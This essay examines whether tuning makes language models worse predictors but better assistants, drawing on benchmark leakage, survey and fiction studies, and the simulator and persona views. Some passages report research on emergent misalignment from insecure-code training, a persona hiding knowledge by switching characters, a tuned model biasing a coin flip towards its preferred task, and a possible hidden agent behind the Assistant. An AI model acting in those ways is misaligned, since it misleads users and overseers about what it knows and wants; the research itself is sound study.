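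*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of a small network that the Chinese video company Bilibili released to show the effect of instruction-like text in training. Pure was trained without such text. Base, which had some in the last phase of training, averaged 64.9 on six standard tests, against 50.6 for Pure. In a more controlled comparison, the team trained two copies of the same unfinished network and made instructions 7% of the text for one of them. That copy scored 51.2% on MMLU and 28.9% on school mathematics, while the other scored 43.8% and 12.8%.

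The copy trained on instructions scored 57.8% on HellaSwag, a test of continuing a scene, while the other copy scored 63.2%. This is weak evidence of the familiar decline in prediction, because between the released models, the instruction-trained one scored higher.

Developers who use someone else's base model may not know what data it was trained on. Zierstek and colleagues further trained a base model, Ministral 3, only on plans and text for novels, but it still solved about half of a set of school mathematics problems posed as instructions. They suspect that the model's original developers had included instruction-like data in its training.

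The training data of some base models also includes the questions used to test them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four public base models a few solved examples and a question from a standard test, then let them continue the text. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often wrote out the next questions in the test, with answers. It reproduced 96% of the problems in one programming test along with the official solutions, in one case copying a spelling mistake. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. Marking every leaked question as wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 tests from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first place among the four models to last.

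A base model that recites the next exam question does very well by the predictor's standard, because that question is what comes next in the training document. But this makes its exam score a bad baseline for measuring what post-training adds or takes away.

Predictors and assistants are still distinct even if the boundary between them is gradual, just as wine and vinegar are distinct even though acidity varies by degree. Bilibili's Pure model is clearly a predictor, and its chat model is clearly an assistant. Whether the model in between is a predictor or an assistant may depend only on what people use it for.

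The blurred boundary is a bigger problem for the idea that tuning gives a network a new purpose, because developers now build that purpose into the base model. Like the two Seed-OSS base models, it also suggests that a network can acquire much of an assistant's behaviour without getting worse at prediction. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, too, mixing in 5% instructions hardly changed the loss on web pages, but it also did little to help later tuning.

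### Two verdicts and no third

None of the three arguments proves a single verdict, but each is partly right. The tuned network is a worse predictor but a better assistant. The *pluralist* answer is that both verdicts are correct, and that one network can be better than the other only for a given purpose.

This answer rests on a general view from Thomson (1992), who suggests in *On Some Ways in Which A Thing Can be Good* that everything good is good in some way. A good dancer has what she calls activity goodness, or being good at doing something. A good hammer has equipment goodness, or being good for use in achieving a purpose, and every purpose provides a separate way of being good. A network can then be good for forecasting web text and bad for answering a question about a lease.

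Even a broken laptop is good for some purpose, such as propping open a door. Showing that a network serves some purpose therefore defends it only if somebody has that purpose.

In *In Defense of an End-Relational Account of Goodness*, Coffey (2014), like Finlay, thinks that "good" relates a thing to a goal, even when the sentence doesn't mention one. Coffey compares the phrase "is in front of me", which works grammatically like "is brown" but expresses a relation between a thing and the speaker. People who say "this network is better" seem to mean something complete, but on this view their claim is incomplete unless they have a goal in mind.

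The choice of purpose matters only where the two standards conflict, so even a pluralist can call a network better if it does better by both. The network that had seen mathematics before tuning had lower loss on both mathematics and web pages, so anyone who cares about either should prefer it. Badly calibrated confidence is worse by both standards, so a pluralist can call it damage.

### Can there be reasons for choosing a purpose?

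Pluralism need not make the choice of purpose arbitrary, because most purposes serve further ones, and facts can count for or against them. The prophet Isaiah wanted swords beaten into ploughshares, and the prophet Joel called for the reverse. A farmer could have good reasons for either, depending on whether an army was coming.

Facts can also show that a network cannot serve a particular purpose. A polling company might want a network to replace its interviews. In Hu and colleagues' tests, even the best model's forecasts were closer to an equal split than to people's real answers. All five models tested on this did worse still when predicting the answers of a particular group, and groups defined by religious practice were the hardest to predict. The company would have good reason to use the network for something more modest, such as trying out its questions.

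Reasons are harder to find when people disagree about what ultimately matters. Coffey thinks that moral goodness is also relative to goals, so any reason for choosing one purpose over another appeals to some further goal. Someone persuaded by Moore would say that reasons can stop at a few things that are good in themselves, such as affection between people and the enjoyment of beauty. Facts about language models don't settle which view is right.

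Developers can often avoid deciding whether advice matters more than social science by publishing both sets of weights. A developer must choose between them if it can afford to support only one model, or if it fears that people will misuse a base model that hasn't been trained to refuse dangerous requests. It then needs reasons that the people who lose by the decision could accept. Its customers' preference for the assistant is a poor reason to give people who were never customers.

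### One choice for three users

Suppose a developer offers a base model with 32 billion weights and the assistant made from it, and each of three people can run only one of the two models.

The person seeking advice wants to know whether her landlord can end her lease early. Given her question, the base model might continue with more questions from tenants, or with a reply from someone who doesn't know the law, because both are common on the web. The assistant is much more likely to address her problem. She doesn't need variety, so she should choose the assistant, though she should check anything important it tells her.

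The researcher modelling public opinion needs to be more specific about what she wants. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three pairs of base and tuned models on 59 economics questions from an American survey. In one test, the models answered as individual respondents, and another language model sorted their replies into the survey's four options. In the other, the models stated the percentage of people who would choose each option. The table shows the results for the larger Olmo 3 pair as the average share of answers that would have to change to match the survey.

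| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Answering as individual respondents | 27.4% | 42.7% |
| Stating the percentages | 22.3% | 18.5% |

If the researcher wants lifelike individual replies, she should choose the base model. Across the three pairs, base models shrank the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans to about 70% of their real size, while tuned models roughly doubled them. If she only wants the percentages, she should choose the tuned model and ask for them directly. She should be cautious with either model. The base model's replies were no more accurate than assuming that all four options are equally popular, which gives an error of 27.1%, although they did better than that assumption on a measure that gives credit for near misses.

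Her choice may also depend on how divided people are. Hu and colleagues found that tuned models beat their base models by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone agreed. The advantage disappeared when disagreement reached the equivalent of about a 76 to 24 split on a yes-or-no question, and base models did better when opinion was more divided. Tuning can help and harm a network even for a single purpose. The researchers estimate that instruction tuning adds 6.5 points on average, probably because the models follow instructions better, and takes away 1.7 by narrowing their answers.

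The novelist wants help with a story she has begun. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut off about 3,000 *New Yorker* stories partway through. A base OLMo model with 32 billion weights and its tuned versions then continued them. The table compares these continuations with the original endings. The last row shows how much the style varied from story to story, with the human authors' variation set to 1.

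| | Human authors | Base model | Fully tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences expressing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences expressing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Variation in style | 1 | 6.0 | 0.5 |

The base model was melodramatic and erratic, and the tuned model was flat. Li, Zhu and colleagues consider whether tuning restrains excess as a good editor would. One reason they give for rejecting the idea is that the tuned model ended up further from the human authors' range of emotion than the base model. Their figures don't support this. On conflict, the tuned model was about 12 points from the human authors, compared with 27 for the base model, and on neutral sentences the two were equally far away.

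Their stronger evidence is that the tuned model wrote in almost the same style whether it was continuing a story from *The New Yorker* or one from a website where anyone can publish, although the human authors' styles were very different. A good editor wouldn't make every writer sound alike. But the study didn't test what readers thought of the endings, and judges in other experiments have strongly preferred tuned models' stories.

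The novelist might therefore choose the base model if she wants strange material that she will cut heavily, and the tuned model if she wants a tidy scene that follows her outline. She might do better with a network that the developer doesn't offer. Zierstek and colleagues trained their base model on about 6,000 out-of-copyright novels. They designed seven tests of opening chapters, and their model beat GPT-5.5 on all of them and Claude Opus 4.8 on four. It left an important question open at the end of the first chapter 32% of the time, compared with less than 8% for each assistant. It was less good at keeping to its own plan, scoring 73% in the first chapter and 51% in the last one tested.

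They trained this network on log loss, so it became a better tool for novelists by learning to predict novels.

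## What follows if a language model is a simulator

Each of these verdicts assumes that the network itself should be judged. In September 2022 janus, who also wrote *Mysteries of mode collapse*, questioned that assumption in the post *Simulators*. janus argued that people who talk to a language model usually judge a speaker that the network happens to be generating. If so, "good predictor" and "good assistant" may not describe the same thing.

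### A rule and the speakers it generates

Janus was writing about base models such as GPT-3, before ChatGPT appeared. Researchers who worried about powerful AI had sorted it into agents, which pursue goals; oracles, which answer questions truthfully; genies, which carry out commands; and tools, which do one job. GPT-3 could behave like any of these, depending on the text it was given, but nobody had trained it to be one. For example, it would continue a villain's plan as readily as the scene in which the plan fails.

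Janus compared the network to the laws of physics. When a student fails an exam, nobody blames the laws of physics, although they governed everything the student did. In a language model, the text so far is like the state of a world, and the network is like the law that determines how likely each next step is. A program draws a token, adds it to the text and applies the law again. Janus called the network a *simulator* and the speakers in its text *simulacra*. One simulator can generate several simulacra with conflicting goals in a single scene, and the scene can end without any of them achieving their goals.

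The simulator view explains why a base model's ability seems to depend on how people prompt it. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* retells the story of a user who got a stupid answer to a question, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart one. The network was continuing a text both times, but only the second text made a clever speaker likely. Janus concluded that a predictor can generate agents with any goals and any level of skill up to its own limit.

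Janus defined a simulator by its training on predictive loss, so the definition fits base models best. Janus left open how far RLHF would move a network away from simulation.

### Role play, the void and the persona

Later versions of the view deal with assistants directly. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, and two colleagues described chatbots as playing roles. Suppose a chatbot says it has thought of an object and a user tries to guess it in twenty questions. The network need not have settled on any object. When the user gives up, it generates one that fits the answers so far, and regenerating that reply may produce a different object. On Shanahan's account, words such as "knows" and "lies" describe the character being played, and many versions of that character remain possible until the text rules them out.

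In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argues that the problem is how little the assistant character was defined at first. Anthropic researchers proposed a helpful, honest and harmless assistant in 2021 and got a base model to play it by showing it fourteen sample conversations. No such assistant existed in the training text, so the network had to guess what it was like. One reply to *the void* calls this the essay's core insight and adds that what people say about language models has since filled in part of the character.

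Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give Anthropic's version of the simulator view. In pretraining, a network learns to simulate many characters, or personas, drawn from real people, fiction and earlier AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They distinguish this character from an "AI assistant", the whole system a company deploys. They think it makes sense to speak of the Assistant's beliefs and goals even if it is doubtful that the network has any.

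These accounts invite three conclusions about standards:

- The assistant's virtues belong to a character, so "good assistant" does not judge the network at all.
- Tuning leaves the network a simulator and merely narrows its target to text that raters like.
- Tuning turns the simulator into an agent, so the old standard lapses.

### Whose virtues are they?

A reader can admire how well Shakespeare wrote Iago without thinking Iago is a good man. If the Assistant is also a character, its honesty and kindness are not traits of the network. We would judge the network only by how well it portrays its characters, and a convincing liar would count as much in its favour as a convincing honest adviser.

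But the character alone can't provide everything users want from an assistant. Marks and colleagues compare assistants' errors, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 or miscounting the letter r in "strawberry", to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have wanted the character to make mistakes, or may not know the correct temperature. In the strawberry case, they suspect that the network itself lacks the knowledge to answer correctly. By the same reasoning, a character described as an excellent doctor is of little use to a patient if the network has learnt no medicine.

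Even a network's honesty can depend on more than the honesty of its characters. In another of their examples, a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the network to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to make Alice lie, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, examining each character separately would reveal no lie, because Bob really doesn't know and Alice never answers. But the user, who thinks she is talking to a single assistant, is left with a false idea of what it can tell her.

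An assistant must also stay in character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in a network's internal activity that tracks how strongly it is behaving as the Assistant. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own workings, often made the model drift away from the Assistant. Keeping activity along this direction within a fixed range made its behaviour more stable. The researchers conclude that post-training steers a model towards the Assistant but ties it there only loosely. If two networks generate equally kind advisers but one drops the role when a user becomes upset, the user has good reason to prefer the other, even though a list of the adviser's virtues would be the same for both.

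So when we call something a "good assistant", we are judging a system that includes the network. But if the Assistant is a character the network simulates, its kindness doesn't show that the network is kind, any more than a network's skill at writing villains shows that it is wicked.

### Tuning as evidence

The idea that tuning only narrows the simulator's target can be stated exactly. Korbak and colleagues read the penalised objective of preference tuning as Bayesian inference, which revises probabilities in the light of evidence. The base model supplies the prior, the probability of each answer before the evidence, and the evidence is that the answer is approved. They set the probability of approval for an answer with reward r at exp(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty.

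A probability can't exceed one, so rewards must be zero or below. In the three-answer example, answer A had a reward of 1 and the others 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes no preference and gives A zero and the others −1. With β at 0.25, a rater would then approve of A every time and of B or C with probability *e*⁻⁴, about once in 55 times. Bayes' rule gives

P(A | approved) = 0.6 × 1 / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.018) = 98.8%

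which is the tuned model's probability for A. The same result comes from filtering. Draw 1,000 answers from the base model and discard those the rater rejects. All 600 copies of A survive, along with about five or six of the 300 copies of B and two of the 100 copies of C. A makes up 98.8% of what is left.

On the original text, the tuned model has a log loss of 2.00 nats and the base model 0.90. On the approved text, the tuned model has a loss of 0.07 and the base model 0.52. No model could predict the approved text better than the tuned one, because its probabilities match that text exactly. Its low variety is also correct for this target, since two answers drawn from the approved text differ only 2.4% of the time.

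On this reading, the penalty sets how strongly the rewards count as evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that a strong penalty makes the update modest, while a very weak one amounts to treating the evidence as certain. With no penalty, the prior has no effect on the result. A developer can also count the same evidence twice, by tuning a network and then repeating the process with the same rewards and the tuned network as the new starting point. The odds on A would then rise from about 82 to 1 after the first round to about 4,500 to 1 after the second, although nobody has learnt anything new about the answers.

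The evidence is less definite than the word "approved" suggests. Korbak and colleagues report that the people who rated InstructGPT's answers agreed with one another 72% of the time. In Anthropic's early work on RLHF, raters agreed with researchers 63% of the time. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish tuning that goes wrong because developers chose a poor target from tuning that fails to reach the target they chose.

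Marks and colleagues describe a broader kind of conditioning, in which training serves as evidence about who is speaking. Suppose a network assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being trustworthy and 1% to it being malicious. By its estimates, a trustworthy programmer slips a security flaw into code once in 1,000 times and a malicious one half the time. A single example of unrequested sabotage then raises the probability of malice from 1% to 83%. If the user had asked for flawed code as an exercise, both kinds of programmer would probably have supplied it, so the probability of malice would barely change.

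The numbers are invented, but experiments show this pattern. Marks and colleagues cite work in which networks trained to write insecure code began to produce text expressing a wish to harm people. When researchers changed the prompts so that users asked for insecure code, this wider effect disappeared. In another experiment, researchers trained a network on many versions of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin replies in German. When asked to respond as Pangolin, the network replied in German, though its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. These results would make sense if training examples act as evidence about a speaker, but not if they only reweight answers to one prompt.

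### Which text is the target?

Li and colleagues found in 2024 that tuned models predicted several kinds of text, including conversations with assistants, worse than their base models did. Whether this refutes the idea that tuning is conditioning depends on whose text the models were predicting.

The tuned models' worse predictions of replies by *other* assistants don't refute the claim that training only conditioned them, because the target is what this Assistant would say with the raters' approval. Their worse predictions of news stories and encyclopaedia articles do count against it. The formula applies separately to each prompt, and a developer normally gives no reward for continuing a news story. Without differences in reward, the formula changes nothing, so the conditioned network should predict the story exactly as the base model does. Evidence about the Assistant's character shouldn't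 matter either, since the Assistant didn't write the news. A defender can use Korbak and colleagues' distinction to say that training had the right target but missed it. The Bayesian account would then describe the training objective but not the finished network.

Answers of equal merit provide another test, because conditioning on approval doesn't change their relative probabilities. B and C, for example, stayed at three to one. No random number is a better answer than another, so if tuning only conditioned Llama 3.1, the tuned versions should have kept the base model's fairly even spread. In West and Potts's experiment, they lost it. Tuning may have made a human-like speaker more probable, which could explain the result, since people asked for a random number tend to say 7. But if a new guess about the speaker can explain any result, the theory no longer predicts much.

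Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers is a simple way to condition on approval. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, RLHF made summaries of different posts more alike, but this filtering did not. This also suggests that RLHF did more than condition on approval, though it may just have applied the preference more strongly.

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, an experiment published in April 2026, tests the idea more directly. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, a tuned model, on invented documents stating that Qwen3 believes some claim even though the claim is false. A network that simply predicts what its character would say should then act as if the claim were true. Qwen3-32B did so moderately when the belief was harmless, and much less when it would harm the user. When the researchers put the information in the prompt instead, the model did not adopt the belief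 at all. Perhaps the network treated a harmful belief as out of character for Qwen3, which would fit the persona view, but that doesn't explain why even harmless beliefs had no effect when they were given in the prompt.

### Asking an assistant to play a user

A simulator should be able to generate speakers other than the Assistant. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the user. Developers use simulated users to test assistants in long conversations, and usually create them by asking an assistant to play the user.

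Naous and colleagues trained two Llama base models on 343,951 real English conversations with ChatGPT. The models learned to predict the user's side, given a short summary of what the user wanted, and to end the conversation with a special token. The researchers then compared these models with assistants that had detailed instructions to write like a user, including to be brief, reveal information gradually and make occasional typos.

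| | Llama 3 8B assistant | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Trained user model, 8B | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording in first messages | 81% | 66% | 74% | 95% | 94% |
| Detector's confidence that a person wrote them | 0.2% | 0.04% | 3% | 80% | 90% |
| Stayed in the user's role | 63% | 80% | 39% | 94% | not tested |
| Kept to the user's aim | 78% | 89% | 71% | 95% | not tested |

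In one test of whether a model could stay in the role of a user, the model asked a multiple-choice question, and its conversation partner said it wasn't sure and asked for the answer. GPT-4o then began answering its own question in about 61% of cases. Assistant models playing the user also rarely ended a conversation at the point where the real user had.

GPT-4o scored 74.6% on programming and mathematics tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when the more realistic trained user model did. Some of the drop may have come from harder tasks rather than more natural speech, because the trained model conveyed less of the necessary information (about 76%, compared with 85% for GPT-4o) and often added extra demands.

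The results only weakly support the abstract's claim that better assistants make worse simulators. In both pairs of assistants that differed in size, the larger one did better on three of the six measures in the full table and worse on the other three. The paper's discussion contains the safer claim that stronger assistants are not *necessarily* better simulators. The models tested are from 2024, and newer assistants may follow such instructions more closely.

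The experiment is also weaker evidence against the simulator view than it seems. When GPT-4o is asked to play a user, the network generates the Assistant imitating a user, rather than generating a user directly. A bad imitation shows that the Assistant imitates users poorly, but the network might still generate good users if allowed to write the user's turn itself.

More surprisingly, the tuned Llama models had lower perplexity on real users' messages than their base models did, meaning they predicted the messages better. On one collection of conversations, with the user's aim supplied, the 8-billion-weight base model had a perplexity of 48 and the tuned model 21. On a second collection the figures were 41 and 36. This contradicts the pattern in Li and colleagues' tests. The prompt format may be responsible, because larger models usually predict better, yet without the user's aim the larger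 base model had a perplexity of 98 on the first collection, compared with 38 for the smaller one.

Base models nonetheless worked better than assistants when Naous and colleagues trained user models from both. On the second collection, the user model made from the 8-billion-weight assistant ended with a perplexity of 27, while the one made from the base model never exceeded 15. They conclude that base models are neutral starting points, which developers can train towards opposite roles. This is close to what janus's view predicts. The result also suggests that tuning a network towards one role makes it harder to train for another, which ordinary conditioning on the Assistant's replies should not do.

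In a 2026 survey experiment, Grief-Albert and colleagues also found that the larger Olmo 3 base model imitated individual respondents better than its tuned version did, while the tuned version was better at stating the percentages. Tuning can therefore make a network a better source of facts about people but worse at imitating them.

### Has the simulator become an agent?

Janus contrasted simulators with agents, and reinforcement learning is the usual way to make an agent. Tuning may therefore replace the simulator, leaving no text that the network ought to match. One reader suggested this in a comment on a critical post about janus, proposing that the numbers a tuned model gives to tokens measure how good each token is by the standard of its tuning, instead of how likely it is to come next.

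The Bayesian formula shows why this is not quite right. The tuned model still gives B three times the probability of C, as the source did. We can see that the raters judged the two equally only by comparing probabilities before and after tuning, because both answers fell to about 3% of their former probability. A tuned model's probabilities therefore reflect both how common an answer was and how much the raters approved of it.

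An agent might still exist behind the character. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network is an alien creature with its own aims that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. (AI researchers call this creature a shoggoth, after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction.) At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system or a physics engine, which runs the character without having any aims. In between, a simple mechanism might choose among characters, for example by switching to whichever keeps the user talking, which would give the system a goal that no character has.

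Some of their evidence favours the view that the network is a simulation engine. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it treated the request as a line from a computer file and continued the file. If the network contained a hidden agent with steady aims, we might have expected that agent to show itself when the Assistant was absent.

Other evidence shows that fine-tuning also changes what the model writes outside the Assistant's turn. In one test, the user tosses a coin to decide which of two tasks to give the Assistant. Heads means calculating the odds of rolling seven with two dice, and tails means working out how to poison a city's water supply. The text stops just before the user reports the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions, with the tasks and the sides of the coin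 varied, it consistently favoured the result that led to the task it preferred. Its base model usually gave each side about 50%.

The outcome of a coin flip doesn't depend on which task the Assistant likes, so this is a clear error by the predictor's standard. The error also shows that the tuned network isn't a neutral simulator with a new character added, but it doesn't establish that an agent controls the network. The network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to the other speakers it generates. Marks and colleagues think their observations don't settle which explanation is right.

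Their general argument against a hidden agent is that developers have already given the network many characters, and adapting one of them is easier than learning to pursue goals from scratch. Evolution similarly adapted the same bones in a common ancestor into wings, flippers and hands. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour with no characters to start from, as it has in chess and Go, and that this could matter more as developers put more effort into post-training.

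Conditioning and agency are also less distinct than they seem. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates Korbak and colleagues' proof for sequences of states, which researchers use to describe an agent acting over many steps. The best agent under a penalised reward is then the agent as it was before training, conditioned on doing well. So evidence that a network pursues goals would not show that it had stopped being a conditioned simulator.

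Even if tuning did create an agent, we would still need a separate reason to judge it by the standard for an assistant. An agent is good as an agent when it achieves its goals, whatever they are, so a capable poisoner is a good agent in this sense. We judge the network as an assistant because of the role people give it. *Lenses, Metaphors, and Meaning* (WillPetillo, Herrington and colleagues, 2025) is the last in a series of essays that treats "tool", "agent" and "simulator" as different ways of thinking about one model. If this view is right, describing the network with a new word can't by itself exempt it from a standard that already applied.

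### Does "simulator" add anything to "predictor"?

Critics of janus think the whole vocabulary of simulation is unnecessary. *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients* lists several, including Habryka, who called the core thesis wrong, and Turner, who thought that talk of simulation often gives a false sense of understanding. In *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*, Beth Barnes doubts that the framing adds much to saying that the model predicts which token would come next in its training data.

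One of her examples is a prompt that describes an expensive experiment nobody has run and asks for the result. A predictor of text would give what a person would have written, and that person would probably have made the result up. Someone who thinks of the network as simulating the world might expect the real result instead.

*You’re not a simulation, ’cause you’re hallucinating* describes a similar case, in which a model takes on the voices of famously truthful characters and reviews films that don't exist. An accurate simulation of such a character would admit to not having heard of the film, but a predictor writes the review because a page that begins like a film review usually continues like one.

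Habryka's counterexample uses a cryptographic hash, a short code that is easy to compute from a message but practically impossible to reverse. A web page may show the hash before the message. The page's author started from the message, but a network reading from left to right has to guess the message from the hash. The network can't repeat the author's steps in that order, so predicting text can require different work from simulating its author.

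Defenders reply that these objections take the word "simulator" too literally. On their reading, the network simulates text, one token at a time, and janus did not claim that it contains a model of the physical world or of each writer's mind. The word is useful because it distinguishes the network from the speakers it generates. People who say only "predictor" may still ask whether GPT-3 is an agent that wants to predict well, and the distinction shows why that question is mistaken. In the case of the film reviews, the network is simulating a page whose author invented both the film and the character's opinion.

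This is a fair defence, but accepting it means losing the predictions that made the view exciting. If a simulated process may be a character, an author, a website or a mixture of all three, we can't use the theory to predict which one will determine the next sentence. Barnes's advice to look at what the training data contained is more useful for that.

For the question of standards, however, the two words do come apart, and an argument by another critic shows how. In *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, Ryan Greenblatt points out that a network can predict very well and still generate badly. Take a good base model and add a token that never occurs in real text. Give this token a 1% chance at every step, and make the network repeat it for ever once it has appeared. On real text the token never comes up, so the change costs only about 0.01 nats per token. But when the network writes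 1,000 tokens of its own, the chance that the nonsense has begun is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ = 99.996%

This network's log loss is nearly as good as before, but it is useless as a simulator. The two standards agree only for a perfect predictor, whose generated text would have exactly the same distribution as real text. Greenblatt suspects that the repetitive loops real models sometimes get stuck in are a milder form of the same problem.

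Log loss measures how well a network predicts text that other people wrote, but a simulator must also continue text it wrote itself. Tuning can improve one of these abilities while worsening the other. In Naous and colleagues' tests, tuned Llama models predicted real users' messages better than their base models did, but an AI detector rated the messages the tuned models generated as almost certainly artificial. A researcher who needs lifelike respondents should therefore check the replies a network generates as well as its perplexity on human replies.

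### A standard for the character and one for the network

On the simulator view, tuning can reduce a network's variety without fault only when the tuned network is exactly as varied as some narrower body of text, such as the answers raters approve of. Some losses are therefore faults by the simulator's own standard, including worse predictions of news stories and a simulated coin that lands on the side the Assistant prefers.

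If a language model is a simulator, part of the standard for judging a predictor also belongs in the standard for judging an assistant. For example, a trainee at a call centre may ask an assistant to play a rude customer so that she can practise. If it becomes polite after two replies or starts solving the problem for her, it has failed as both a simulator and an assistant because it didn't stay in character. The Assistant's usual politeness doesn't excuse this, since she asked for rudeness.

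A developer cannot use the simulator view to decide which text a network should predict. Whether raters reward accuracy or flattery, their ratings define a body of approved answers, and the same algebra makes a network tuned on those ratings the ideal predictor of those answers.
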